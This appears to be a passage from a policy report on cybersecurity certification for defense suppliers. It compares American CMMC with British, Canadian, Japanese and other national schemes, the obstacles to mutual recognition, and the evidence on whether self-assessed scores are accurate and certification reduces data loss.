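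| Australia | Firms with classified, weapons or base security work, or a contract that requires membership | Essential Eight, Maturity Level 2 | Department of Defence, plus yearly self-reports | All eight strategies since November 2025 | Only as partial evidence |
| Japan | Contractors and subcontractors with "information to be protected" | National standard modeled on SP 800-171 | Ministry of Defense | Contracts from fiscal 2023 | No general arrangement known |
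| South Korea | Firms with designated defense technology | National law; planned K-CMMC | Government | Law since 2016; K-CMMC planned | No general arrangement known |
| Germany (VS-NfD) | Firms whose contract involves VS-NfD material | Government leaflet | Mainly the firm | Long-standing | No certificate involved |
| EU (NIS2) | Medium and large firms in listed sectors, not defense suppliers as such | General duties in national law | National authorities | National laws due October 2024 | No certificate required |

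### What each choice gains

Canada and Japan have built on the American requirements, and South Korea plans to. The main benefit is that suppliers can reuse their work. An Ontario supplier that writes a security plan and installs multifactor authentication for Canadian Level 2 has done much of what an American customer will ask for. Governments also avoid having to write and maintain a standard from scratch.

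A country that copies the American controls depends on decisions made in Washington. Canada followed NIST to Revision 3 of the controls and now has a newer text than the DoD, the foreign buyer it most wanted to match. Copying the controls did not bring recognition either. Each country chooses separately how to check its suppliers. In Japan, the defense ministry does the audits itself, so suppliers pay no assessor, but the number of audits depends on how many inspectors the ministry has.

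Australia and Germany keep control of their own rules. Australia can combine cybersecurity with checks on staff, ownership and buildings, and can change its requirements when attackers change their methods. But its exporters may have to meet two standards. An Adelaide firm with American customers has to satisfy SP 800-171 for them and demonstrate the Essential Eight at home. National control has not given Australian suppliers stable rules either, since they reached the full set of eight strategies only months before the government announced its replacement. Germany's lighter rules cost a small firm less but give the government less evidence that the firm follows them.

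The right choice for a country depends a good deal on where its suppliers sell. The Canadian evaluators compared their program with those of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and found that only Canada had made access to foreign defense markets an explicit goal. The reason is Canada's reliance on the United States, where more than half of its defense exports go, according to a chief executive whom Trinh interviewed.

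## Why does one ally's certificate not count with another?

A foreign company that keeps CUI on its own computers must meet the same requirements as an American company, and a certificate from its own government does not replace the American assessment. Canada may accept a CMMC status case by case, but the DoD does not accept Canadian certificates. No two allies are publicly known to have a general agreement to recognize each other's certificates. A supplier that works for two countries' defense ministries therefore has to prove to each that the same server is secure.

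### What the DoD told foreign suppliers

While the DoD was writing its program rule, some foreign companies and governments asked it to let host countries do the assessments, accept self-assessments from foreign firms, give foreign firms more time, or accredit assessors under other international standards. The Department of Defense (2024) agreed to none of these requests. Its responses, published with the rule in October 2024, rely mainly on equal treatment. It said that the requirements depend on the information a company handles, "regardless of where the company is headquartered or operates", and that foreign firms get no special accommodations because the program affects American firms just as much.

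On certificates issued by other countries, the DoD wrote that "recognition of the standards of other nations occurs through negotiation of international arrangements", and that such negotiation was beyond the scope of the rule. It did not answer commenters who asked how a country could start the process and how long it would take. It did write that an agreement between governments could supersede the rule's requirements. The rule therefore contains no process for recognizing foreign certificates, but it does not forbid the DoD to create one.

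The DoD also declined commenters' suggestions that it accept American security standards from health care and from electricity grid operators. It has no arrangement to accept other federal agencies' checks in place of CMMC. The only substitute the rule allows is an earlier inspection by DIBCAC, the DoD's own team, with a perfect score of 110. The DoD described its own certificate as "portable" because the holder may show it to anyone as evidence of good security.

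The DoD also noted that many countries are adopting NIST's standards, which should reduce the burden on suppliers. Shared standards do make the protections easier to provide, because a firm can install one set of login tools for two customers, but suppliers must still be checked twice. Japan and Canada both based their standards on SP 800-171, yet their suppliers also need an American score.

### Canada's request and Britain's objection

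Canada asked for reciprocal recognition before the rule was final. Inside Cybersecurity's *Canadian government urges DOD to establish reciprocity* (2024) quotes Canada's submission, which called such recognition "paramount" for a "seamless, secure, and efficient" supply chain between the two countries. According to the Department of Defense (DoD), the Canadian program office also warned that Canadian companies could be at a disadvantage and proposed a single accreditation body for both countries' assessors. The DoD's reply did not take up that proposal.

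The refusal forced Canada to redesign its program and made the program less attractive to contractors. In consultations before the American decision, most contractors strongly preferred a Canadian certificate that the DoD would accept. Officials whom Public Services and Procurement Canada interviewed afterward expected less interest from industry, particularly from small firms that would have to pay for both certificates. With less demand, fewer assessors would apply for accreditation, and the Standards Council of Canada depends on their fees to cover its costs. Several officials suggested seeking recognition from Britain, Australia, New Zealand or the European Union instead, though another thought the schemes differed too much.

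The British government had a different worry, foreign access to the systems that suppliers use for British defense work. *Compliance with Cyber Security Requirements from Other Nations* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's amended version of Notice 2021/03, raises "sovereignty concerns" about this access. The American clauses give DoD inspectors access to a contractor's premises, systems and staff, and let the DoD examine equipment after an incident. If a British firm keeps both countries' drawings on one server, an American investigator who copies the disk also copies the British drawings.

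The notice does not forbid British firms to comply with American rules. It tells them to warn the foreign customer that there may be problems with any contract term that requires them to:

- share the results of security assessments;
- carry out assessments against another country's requirements; or
- let foreign representatives into their systems to investigate an incident.

If the customer will not remove or neutralize such terms, the supplier must inform the ministry. When the terms are American, the supplier should also tell the customer that the two governments are still in talks and advise it to inform the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the DoD office that handles industrial security with other governments. A large aerospace company might negotiate on this basis, but a forty-person machine shop that asks an American submarine builder to delete a federal clause will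 more likely lose the order.

In the notice, the ministry also wrote that it was discussing "mutual recognition and reciprocity" with partners including the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to reduce or eliminate duplicate checks. It described its instructions as interim and promised further advice once the talks ended. That advice has not appeared. The ministry updated its official list of notices, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), on 2 December 2026, and the list still includes notice 2021/03 with no successor. One of the two American clauses that the notice cites no longer exists, and the DoD has rewritten the other.

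### One workshop, two ministries

Suppose our machine shop in Sheffield makes valve bodies for a British submarine builder and wins a similar order from an American one. The British order is rated Level 2 and includes drawings marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The American order includes CUI and requires CMMC Level 2. The shop keeps all the drawings on one file server and has decided to get a British certificate, which the Ministry of Defence accepts as evidence of the required controls.

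| Task | British order | American order | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Account on the ministry's online tool | Federal supplier registration, a company code, and accounts for the DoD's databases | Nothing |
| Draw the boundary | All business-critical operations | Systems that hold CUI, and those connected to them | Equipment lists and network diagrams |
| Install protections | 139 controls | 110 requirements | Most of the technology |
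| Prove compliance | Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessment and a 73-page questionnaire | A security plan and a score based on 320 objectives | Much of the evidence, but no result |
| Confirm each year | Renewed Cyber Essentials Plus, an attestation and the questionnaire again | A senior official's affirmation | Nothing |
| Report an incident | Immediately, to the ministry's reporting center and the customer | Within 72 hours, to the DoD | The facts of the incident |

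Registration is only a nuisance. Foreign firms told the Department of Defense (DoD) that its systems were not designed for their address formats, and the DoD replied that they can get company codes in the same way as American firms or use codes issued through NATO. But under the DoD's 2025 contract rule, a bidder must list an identifier for every system that will hold the contract's data, and the contracting officer may not award the contract if any of those systems lacks a current status under the American program.

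The shop can reuse much of its evidence. Its British assessor will have seen monthly vulnerability scans and a setting that locks an account after ten failed logins. SP 800-171 Revision 2 requires contractors to scan periodically and limit failed logins, but doesn't specify how often or how many, so the same reports and screenshots will work for both assessments. Staff training records, visitor logs and the computer inventory should also be reusable.

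In September 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published a document showing where the British controls align fully or partly with other standards, including SP 800-171, ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and Cyber Essentials, so that firms can reuse evidence. The Defence Cyber Protection Partnership's *Guidance for adopting other standards to meet requirements of DefStan 05-138* (2019) had already recorded industry's wish to use international standards in place of the British model. The partnership compared ISO 27001 and SP 800-171 with the British standard and concluded that the standards varied in the requirements they addressed.

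### Where the mapping fails

The mapping document covers Revision 3 of SP 800-171, but the DoD scores contractors against Revision 2, so the shop has to find the British control, look up its counterpart in Revision 3, and work out which Revision 2 requirement that counterpart replaced. NIST's published comparison of the two revisions makes the last step possible, but the shop's office manager has to do it for each of the 110 requirements.

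A control that matches Revision 3 may not satisfy Revision 2. Revision 2 requires encryption software validated by the U.S. federal program, whereas Revision 3 leaves a blank for the type of encryption. A shop could therefore meet a British control that fully matches Revision 3 and still lose three points under Revision 2 because its software lacks American validation.

Multifactor authentication causes a different problem. The British standard requires it at Level 2 for critical and sensitive systems. If the shop persuades its British assessor that the terminal beside the milling machine is neither critical nor sensitive, the night shift can keep logging in with only a password. The American rules require a second proof of identity from anyone who opens the drawings on the server over the network, however the shop classifies the terminal. If the shop reused its British answer in the American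 assessment, its American score would be too high even though its British certificate was valid.

The British scheme also requires work that earns no credit in the American one, including the yearly exfiltration test.

Finally, the mapping document has no force outside Britain. The ministry can decide what evidence it will accept for its own standard, but it cannot tell an American assessor what to accept. In *Navigating Defence Procurement Cyber Security Compliance*, a post on the website of the British security firm Arcanum, the firm's consultant Abercrombie writes that the people behind the British scheme first intended it to be interchangeable with CMMC, but "that mutual recognition hasn't happened". He still considers British Level 2 a large step toward the American market, which seems fair for the technology but optimistic about the paperwork.

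### Two revisions of one standard

The United States and Canada also base their certifications on different NIST revisions. The Government of Canada describes its standards as "technically identical" to the 172 controls in NIST's two publications, which it calls the backbone of CMMC. However, CMMC uses only 134 requirements, 110 from Revision 2 and 24 from the supplement. At Level 2, Canada lists 98 controls against the American 110. The smaller number does not make the Canadian level easier, since NIST merged some requirements in Revision 3 and added others.

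Crowell & Moring's *Canadian CMMC?* (2025) calls the differences between the revisions significant and concludes that mutual recognition "does not appear feasible, at least for now". The firm adds that the DoD has said CMMC will eventually move to Revision 3 and had begun to discuss letting contractors adopt it voluntarily.

This obstacle is real but probably not the main one. The DoD declined to recognize foreign certificates about six months before Canada's standard took effect in April 2025, and it did not cite revisions as a reason. Moving to Revision 3 would also not remove the obstacle entirely, because each government can fill in the blanks for itself. The two would have to agree on the values as well as the text.

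### A network or a company

American and British certificates cover different things. As the Department of Defense explained, CMMC certifies a network, not the company that owns it, while Britain certifies a legal entity's business-critical operations.

An American status for three isolated computers would not show the British ministry whether the Sheffield shop could keep delivering valves after an attack. A British certificate for the whole company might not meet the DoD's needs either, because the British definition may leave out an archive that the shop does not need for its daily operations. If that archive contains American CUI, the DoD wants an assessor to examine it.

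Even within CMMC, the DoD does not assume that a certificate for one network covers another. If a company with a certified main network sets up a separate segment outside the certified boundary, the certificate does not cover that segment. The segment may rely on some of the main network's protections, such as a shared firewall, but an assessor must examine it separately. A recognition agreement would have to require both countries' assessors to describe the boundaries of what they certify in the same way, so that an American official could see whether a British certificate covered a particular server.

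### Who may assess

The DoD relies on outside assessors because it controls who can become one. An assessment firm must work under the Cyber AB's accreditation, pass a DIBCAC assessment of its own network, and undergo a review of foreign ownership, control or influence. Individual assessors need a government background investigation or one the DoD accepts as equivalent. British certification bodies answer to IASME and Canadian ones will answer to the Standards Council of Canada, and the DoD cannot suspend the certifiers in either country for poor work.

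Nationality alone does not disqualify an assessor. The Department of Defense wrote that foreign firms and citizens may assess contractors, in the United States or abroad, if they meet the same conditions as American ones, and that American assessors may work overseas. According to the Cyber AB's *Press Releases* (2026), the program includes individuals and companies from 30 countries, but the releases do not give the number of assessors among them.

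A British certification body could qualify under both schemes, visit the Sheffield shop once, and write two reports from the same interviews and tests. The shop would save travel costs and staff time but still pay for two certificates. The certification body would have to meet both schemes' conditions, so only one with many transatlantic clients would find this worthwhile. Commenters asked the DoD to exempt companies in allied countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, from the ownership review. The DoD replied that governments would have to settle that between themselves.

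The assessors' qualifications are nonetheless one of the easier matters to settle. The program rule requires the Cyber AB and the assessment firms to meet international standards for accreditation and inspection, which accreditation bodies in other countries also use. Two governments could start from those standards and add the background checks each needs.

### Where the data may be stored

If the Sheffield shop stores American drawings with a British cloud company, that company must have FedRAMP authorization or its equivalent. A British certificate for the shop does not establish this. The ministry has its own notice on cloud security for OFFICIAL information, so a cloud service could meet the British rules without meeting the American ones.

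Foreign suppliers asked how they could comply if only American providers had authorization. The Department of Defense answered that FedRAMP and its equivalent are open to foreign providers, so other countries do not need to build their own version. But a small British provider would have to pay for the process to serve perhaps a handful of defense customers. The shop will probably find it easier to buy an American service for the American drawings, which will leave it with two storage systems to manage.

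The conflict gets worse after a cyber incident. Clause 7012 requires the shop to let the DoD investigate affected systems, while notice 2021/03 calls for the shop to warn its customer about such access. The shop could reduce the conflict by keeping the two countries' drawings on separate servers, so that American investigators can work without seeing British files. Separate servers cost more, though, and do not bring recognition any closer.

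### Who can punish a false statement

If the shop's director signs an American affirmation knowing that a protection is missing, the US government can sue the shop under the False Claims Act. The act also applies to subcontractors whose false statements cause someone else to submit a false claim. The government may have difficulty collecting money from a company with no American assets, but the company would be unlikely to win American work again.

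The British attestation goes to a British certification body under a British contract. The British ministry can enforce its own contract terms, but the DoD has no equally direct claim if the attestation is false.

This is a good reason for the DoD to want its own affirmation, but a weak one for rejecting another country's assessment. An agreement could let the Sheffield shop submit its British assessment in place of an American one and still require the director to sign the American affirmation. The DoD would keep all its legal powers. It could not give them up in an agreement anyway, because it has no authority to change the act, as it told worried contractors in 2024.

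### No agreement for unclassified data

Allies exchange classified information and confirm each other's clearances under bilateral security agreements. These agreements do not cover CUI, because it is not classified. The United States abolished its lowest classification, Restricted, in 1953, so some material that Germany protects as VS-NfD would be unclassified in the United States.

DTSA and the Canadian government are negotiating an update to their industrial security memorandum, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada. Officials interviewed for the department's evaluation thought the negotiations had contributed to the Canadian program's delays, and the evaluation gives no date for an agreement. The evaluators described the American rule as a decision to prohibit bilateral recognition, but the DoD's text lets an agreement between governments override the rule. The continued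 negotiations suggest that neither side regards the matter as closed.

Governments can write agreements that cover sensitive information below the classified levels. The UK Ministry of Defence's list includes an arrangement with Canada whose title refers to handling and transmitting "classified and protected information", and "protected" is the Canadian label for sensitive material that is not classified. It is easier for two countries to agree on how to handle and send each other's material than on whose assessor to believe.

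In 2024, under AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, the US State Department exempted many transfers of military goods and technical data among approved companies in the three countries from export licensing. The exemption can let an American firm send a valve drawing to the Sheffield shop without a license, but it does not change what the shop must do to protect the drawing. No AUKUS arrangement on accepting each other's cybersecurity certificates is publicly known. If the exemption works as intended, more British and Australian firms will hold American drawings, and more of them will need an American score on top of their national certificate.

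### Joint assessments

In October 2024, the DoD told one commenter that "no foreign actors have any role" in administering CMMC. Fourteen months later, the Defense Contract Management Agency's *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (2025) gave partner governments a small role by allowing their assessors to work beside DIBCAC on assessments of foreign companies. These joint assessments are the closest thing the DoD has to shared checking.

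The rules cover three situations:

- a foreign company asks for a CMMC Level 3 assessment;
- a foreign firm wants to become an outside assessor and must first pass a Level 2 assessment itself; or
- DIBCAC carries out a High assessment, its most thorough check against SP 800-171, of a foreign company.

Scheduling takes at least 90 days. The partner's assessors must be government employees, or contractors working directly for their government in a role equivalent to a cleared American adviser's. They complete the same training as DIBCAC's inspectors, and their leadership confirms their qualifications every year. The CMMC program office arranges background checks. The assessors write their notes in English, and their government provides an interpreter.

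DIBCAC leads every joint assessment. The American lead agrees the plan with the partner and gives it a copy of the report, but has final authority over whether the company meets each requirement. For example, if British and American inspectors at a Sheffield company disagree about whether a shared password breaks a requirement, the American view prevails. Only the lead enters the result in the DoD's databases for these assessments. The partner has a larger role in appeals, which a joint team handles, though the rules do not cover what happens if that team disagrees.

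The assessors test only for compliance with American requirements. The rules do not oblige either government to accept findings made under the other's national scheme, or provide for American inspectors to join a British assessment. A British company that passed would still need any British evidence its contracts required. But the British ministry would have the full report and could choose to rely on it.

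Even so, the rules address two of the obstacles. Having a British official present should ease the worry about foreigners examining British systems, and American inspectors can learn whether their British colleagues reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. DIBCAC also decides how many of its own people to send, based partly on its earlier work with the partner country and that country's cybersecurity knowledge. A partner with a good record might therefore supply most of the team, with one American making the decisions.

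This arrangement covers few companies, because DIBCAC inspects few and the rules do not apply to the ordinary Level 2 assessments that private assessors carry out. Our forty-person shop would meet a joint team only if the DoD selected it for a High assessment. With Level 3 suspended, the rules are probably most likely to be used in the DoD's own High assessments.

### Why product certificates cross borders

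Governments have solved a similar problem for security products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for testing them. A manufacturer lists its product's security functions, an approved laboratory tests whether they work, and a national certification body reviews the tests and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany signed the first version in 1998, and more than 30 countries now belong, including many that accept certificates but do not issue them.

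In the early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries each had their own criteria for evaluating products, so a manufacturer might have to put one product through several evaluations. The governments merged the criteria into one text, wrote a common method for applying it, and only then agreed to accept each other's results. By contrast, other governments copied or adapted SP 800-171, an American text. NIST can revise it, and the DoD can choose to keep using the older version. Canada adopted the newest version and so ended up out of step with the DoD.

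Experts from other members also examine how a country's certification body works before its certificates count, and they return periodically. British officials therefore don't have to take an unfamiliar Canadian laboratory on trust. DIBCAC's joint assessments could become a similar arrangement for defense suppliers if each side inspected the other.

Product certificates are recognized abroad partly because every copy of a firewall model is the same when it leaves the factory, so a test in Ottawa gives information about a unit in Canberra. The Sheffield shop's certificate covers a single network, which changes whenever somebody buys a laptop. A foreign ministry that accepted this certificate would need to know what the assessor examined and whether the shop had changed it since. Product testing is also less politically delicate, because a laboratory can test a firewall without entering a building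 where the owner keeps another government's drawings.

Even under this arrangement, a government can refuse recognition where national security or its own law requires it, and buyers may still demand extra tests. In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement from the first four of seven levels of testing to the first two, except for products that meet a set of requirements the members wrote together. They wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which suggests that certificates had been hard to compare despite a shared standard and regular inspections.

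The United States and Canada go further with encryption software. Since 1995, NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency have jointly run the program that validates it, and Revision 2 requires this validation. A Canadian government check therefore already counts toward one of the 110 American requirements, though it covers the software and not the firm that uses it.

### The case against recognition

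The DoD suffers the damage if a foreign assessor passes a weak network. Suppose a British certification body missed the shared password at the Sheffield shop and an intruder used it to copy American valve drawings. The US Navy would be harmed, but the assessor would answer to a British company and the shop to a British ministry. Governments therefore have good reason to want control over the assessors they rely on.

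The standards also differ. A British buyer may accept an open-ended improvement plan, whereas CMMC sets a deadline, and British Level 1 is less strict about multifactor authentication. If the DoD recognized the British certificate as a whole, it would waive some of its requirements for foreign suppliers only.

American suppliers would object to that. Abercrombie puts the price of a British certificate between £2,000 at Level 0 and about £30,000 for a large organization at Level 3, compared with $30,000 to $150,000 for a small or medium-sized firm under CMMC. These figures are rough and come from a company that sells advice on certification, in a post that wrongly states that American contractors had 60 days to become certified. But if the gap is close to that wide, British firms could underbid American ones for work on the same drawings, and American firms might go to Britain for a cheaper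 certificate.

Recognition would also expose each country to the other's weakest assessors. If the United States accepted certificates from five allies, a careless assessor in any of them could let a poorly protected supplier into American programs. The governments could inspect each other's assessors, as they do for security products, but the DoD already has too few inspectors.

Supporters of recognition can point out that if an allied government such as Britain's confirms that an engineer holds a security clearance, the United States accepts the answer and may then show the engineer classified material. It seems odd, then, to reject a British assessment for unclassified drawings. However, a government investigates the engineer, whereas the supplier chooses and pays a private firm to do the assessment. This difference weakens the analogy for ordinary certificates, but not for checks that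 allied governments make themselves, as Japan's defense ministry does.

The strongest argument for the Department of Defense's caution is that the case for equivalence rests mostly on comparing lists of controls. Governments rarely publish how often each scheme's assessors miss a serious weakness, and the department declined to publish even DIBCAC's results when commenters asked for them. A few dozen joint assessments, in which both teams record their findings separately before comparing them, would be better evidence than another document mapping one scheme's controls to another's.

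### After the suspension

The American suspension has reduced what allies would gain from recognition. Before July 2026, the Sheffield shop could expect to pay for an outside American assessment as well as its British one. By the DoD's estimates for small firms, the suspension has already removed about two-thirds of the expense that recognition might have saved it. The British and Canadian governments now have less reason to pursue an agreement, especially while the DoD has not ruled out cancelling CMMC.

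The DoD also has less to offer in a mutual recognition deal. Britain and Canada are adding outside assessments, and a Level 2 status based on an American company's own scoring is not equivalent to one. If Canada puts its Level 2 into contracts in spring 2027 as planned, its officials will have to decide whether to accept an American bidder's self-assessment. If they don't, American firms may need a Canadian assessor.

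That could eventually shift the pressure toward Washington. Until now, foreign firms have complained most about duplicate checks, but American companies that sell to Britain are starting to face them too. The first requirement is Level 0, which the Ministry of Defence has asked all its suppliers to hold by the end of December 2026. Lockheed Martin already has a British certificate at Level 3, and a few more such cases would give large American contractors a reason to ask the DoD for an agreement.

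The review of CMMC is also a convenient time to negotiate, since the DoD may rewrite the rule anyway. The Cyber AB asked the task force to consider the program's effects abroad before changing it. Two of the task force's longer-term options would help. Moving to Revision 3 would bring the DoD closer to Canada's text and to the British mapping document, and giving credit for other security frameworks might let a British firm use part of its certificate. The Sheffield shop would still have to enter an American score until the British and American governments signed an agreement.

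## Are certified contractors better protected?

Governments disagree about whose certificate should count, but none has published good evidence that its own certificate prevents theft. To be worth its price, a certificate has to rest on an accurate score, and a firm with an accurate high score has to lose less data than it would have otherwise. Investigators have gathered a fair amount of evidence about accuracy, most of which suggests that self-assessments are unreliable, but almost nobody has measured thefts.

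### What inspectors found

The Secretary of Defense asked the DoD's inspector general to examine contractors' networks on 8 June 2018, the day the Washington Post reported the theft from the Navy's contractor. The resulting report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), does not mention that theft. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth at least $1 million. They had to drop 17 because the contract had expired, the firm had no CUI, or it kept its CUI on government systems. They added one firm from an earlier audit and looked at another only for its handling of a security incident, so they tested protections at nine firms. Of these nine:

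- at least seven did not use multifactor authentication consistently;
- seven allowed weak passwords;
- eight were too lax about locking idle sessions and limiting failed logins;
- six were slow to repair known vulnerabilities;
- six did not protect CUI on removable media such as USB sticks;
- three did not review their systems for unusual activity.

All nine audited contractors had signed contracts containing clause 7012. The system administrator at one told the auditors that he considered multifactor authentication a financial hardship for small businesses and not standard for them. Officials at another thought that strong locks on the building made multifactor authentication unnecessary. A third installed it during the audit, which suggests that an inspection can improve security at the inspected firm, regardless of what it reveals about other firms.

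Nine firms are too few to represent the industry, and the auditors did not choose them by a statistical method. Some findings also reflect a dispute about how strict the rules should be. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and a lock after three failed logins, but SP 800-171 sets neither number, and the DoD chief information officer's office refused to impose them. The findings on multifactor authentication are harder to dispute because the standard plainly requires it.

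Later audits found much the same. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combines five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. In four of the five, some contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and some left known vulnerabilities unrepaired. The office also helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors suspected of lying about their security, and all five had been slow to find or repair vulnerabilities. By October 2023, DoD officials had not completed 24 of the audits' 116 recommendations, some of which were four years old.

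None of this evidence compares a reported score with a measured one. The scores did not exist until 2020, so the 2019 auditors could only compare a firm's practice with its contract. DIBCAC is in the best position to compare the scores, but the DoD does not publish DIBCAC's results. The closest published figure comes from John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency. He said that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years complied with SP 800-171, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news.

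Ellis's figure does not distinguish between noncompliant firms that miss one of the 110 requirements and those that miss a hundred. It also leaves out what the companies had claimed, and some may have openly reported low scores.

Some failures also matter less than others. In Federal News Network's *Risk & Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026), Nick DelRosso, who leads DIBCAC, said contractors struggle most with multifactor authentication and federally validated encryption. He explained that some firms already own suitable encryption software and only need to turn on its validated mode. Encrypted files stolen from such a firm might be about as hard to read as files encrypted in validated mode. A firm without multifactor authentication is in much more danger, since an attacker may need only one employee's password.

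### Two false scores

The Justice Department has settled two cases in which both the claimed score and the measured score are public.

| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP |
|---|---|---|
| Score the firm reported | 110, in October 2021 | 104, in January 2021 |
| Score an assessor found | −170, in February 2024 | −142, in July 2022 |
| Difference | 280 points | 246 points |
| Who found it | DIBCAC | A consultant |
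| How the case began | The DIBCAC assessment | A whistleblower's lawsuit |
| Settlement | $507,144, in June 2026 | $4.6 million, in 2025 |

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, managed inventory and facilities for the Navy's oceanographic command. It claimed a perfect score of 110, according to the settlement as reported in DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* gives only the measured score, −170. By the DoD's scoring weights, a firm with that score can have met at most 34 of the 110 requirements, and possibly as few as eight.

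The government alleged that LOGZONE's failures began in May 2021, five months before the firm reported a perfect score. If so, a decline in the network during the more than two years between that claim and the inspection would not fully explain them. The firm settled the allegations, and no court has found it liable.

The penalty was large for the size of the work. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) puts the Navy's payments under the two contracts at about $682,000, and LOGZONE agreed to pay back about three-quarters of that. This ought to frighten other small contractors, but they may also notice that LOGZONE's perfect score stood for 28 months before anyone tested it.

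MORSECORP, a Massachusetts firm that worked for the Army and the Air Force, admitted the facts in its case. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, it had no consolidated security plan for its systems from January 2018 to January 2021, when it reported a score of 104. For more than four years, it also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the DoD's requirements. A consultant told the firm its real score in July 2022, but the firm left the old one in the DoD's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The whistleblower received $851,000.

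These cases show that a self-reported score can be wrong by almost the full width of the scale. They do not show how many scores are wrong, because firms that report their scores truthfully, whether −142 or 104, are not sued over them. LOGZONE's settlement was the first of its kind made public in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, which could mean that false scores are rare or that the government seldom catches them.

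### Contractors' doubts about their own scores

Contractors have become less confident that their CMMC scores are accurate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors that Merrill Research carried out in May 2026 for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, even though the average score rose from 33 to 51 between 2025 and 2026.

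An earlier edition of the survey put the average score at −12, according to Defense and Munitions. If contractors' answers are right, the average has risen 63 points to 51 in a short time. Some of that is probably real improvement, since contractors also reported using more security tools. But 51 is still far below the 88 that a firm needs for conditional status at Level 2, so many contractors are evidently willing to report low scores, even though others, such as LOGZONE, have reported inflated ones.

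The fall in confidence has at least two possible explanations. Scores may have become less accurate as firms hurried to meet the first phase of CMMC in November 2025. Or firms may have learned more about what assessors demand and realized how loosely they had scored themselves, in which case the scores are no less accurate than before. The suspension of outside assessments cannot be the cause, because it came two months after the survey.

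CyberSheath benefits from either explanation, since a contractor that doubts its score is a likely customer. Its 2019 blog post *Recent DOD Audit on Controlled Unclassified Information Finds Contractors Not Secure* used the inspector general's findings in the same way, asking readers whether they were ready for audits. The numbers may still be accurate, but the company decides which questions to ask and which answers to publicize.

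Survey results depend heavily on the questions asked. *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, from another vendor, Kiteworks, reports that 96% of contractors were confident their score would withstand scrutiny, far above CyberSheath's 65%. It also reports that only 29% had both a current score in the DoD's database and a file-sharing platform with FedRAMP authorization, and treats the gap between 96% and 29% as overconfidence. Kiteworks sells such a platform. A machine shop that keeps its drawings on a server in its own office does not need FedRAMP authorization, so it would fail Kiteworks' test even if its score were accurate.

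In August 2026 the trade publication MeriTalk reported on a study in which 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Of those assessed, 97% had used a consultant or managed service provider to prepare. More than a third failed the first time, even though nearly all had paid for help and presumably thought they were ready. These firms had also volunteered for assessment, so a typical contractor assessing itself would probably do worse.

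The Cyber AB had a similar experience and admitted that its staff scored their own network less rigorously than outsiders did. The organization has a financial interest in outside assessment, but the admission is easier to believe because it embarrasses an accreditation body. If its staff could not score their own network reliably, even an honest office manager at a forty-person machine shop will struggle too.

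Self-assessed scores are therefore unreliable, usually in the contractor's favor.

### Do certified firms lose less data?

Britain has the most figures on this, because Cyber Essentials has existed since 2014. The British government often cites the figure that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. In a government-commissioned evaluation published in 2024, most certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks.

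The 92% figure does not show that the certificate caused the difference, because careful owners may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that careful owners update their computers, delete old accounts and ask questions about strange emails, and that one in a thousand of their machine shops makes an insurance claim each year. Careless owners do none of this, and twenty in a thousand of their shops make a claim. If only careful owners get certified, and the uncertified shops are half careful and half careless, certified shops will make one claim per thousand and uncertified shops 10.5. Certified shops would then have about 90% fewer claims, even though the certificate changed nobody's behavior.

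The controls do help in this example, since the careful owner has fewer claims largely because she does the things on the Cyber Essentials list. But it is unknown whether a careless owner would make fewer claims after being forced to certify. That case matters to a defense ministry because its requirements are compulsory. A reluctant owner may install the updates for the assessment and stop a month later.

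Insurance claims are also a poor measure of the losses that defense ministries fear. Firms claim for events that cost them money, such as criminals locking their files or diverting a payment. A contractor that loses the Navy's valve drawings to spies has little of its own to claim for. A certificate could therefore cut claims by 92% without reducing espionage.

In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University tested the five Cyber Essentials controls rather than the firms that use them, which avoided the problem that careful owners may be more likely to get certified. They took a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet and found that the controls would fully or partly block attacks on small companies' networks in nearly all cases. This is good evidence that the controls work against attackers who use publicly known methods, provided that a firm applies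 them properly. But a foreign intelligence service can also use unpublished vulnerabilities or spend months deceiving one employee.

There are no comparable American figures. Redspin, a company that assesses contractors for CMMC, surveyed firms about perceived benefits. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 75% of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond eligibility for contracts, and 58.3% of those cited better security. That is about 44% of all respondents, a modest share given that most of the firms were already certified or working toward certification.

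In a letter, the Cyber AB ranked multifactor authentication as the most important protection, followed by limits on what each user can access, monitoring of system logs, and prompt repair of vulnerabilities. The ranking is plausible and matches the gaps that the inspector general repeatedly found, but the letter gives no data to support it. Some of the attacks it lists, such as fraudulent money transfers, target a firm's bank account rather than its drawings.

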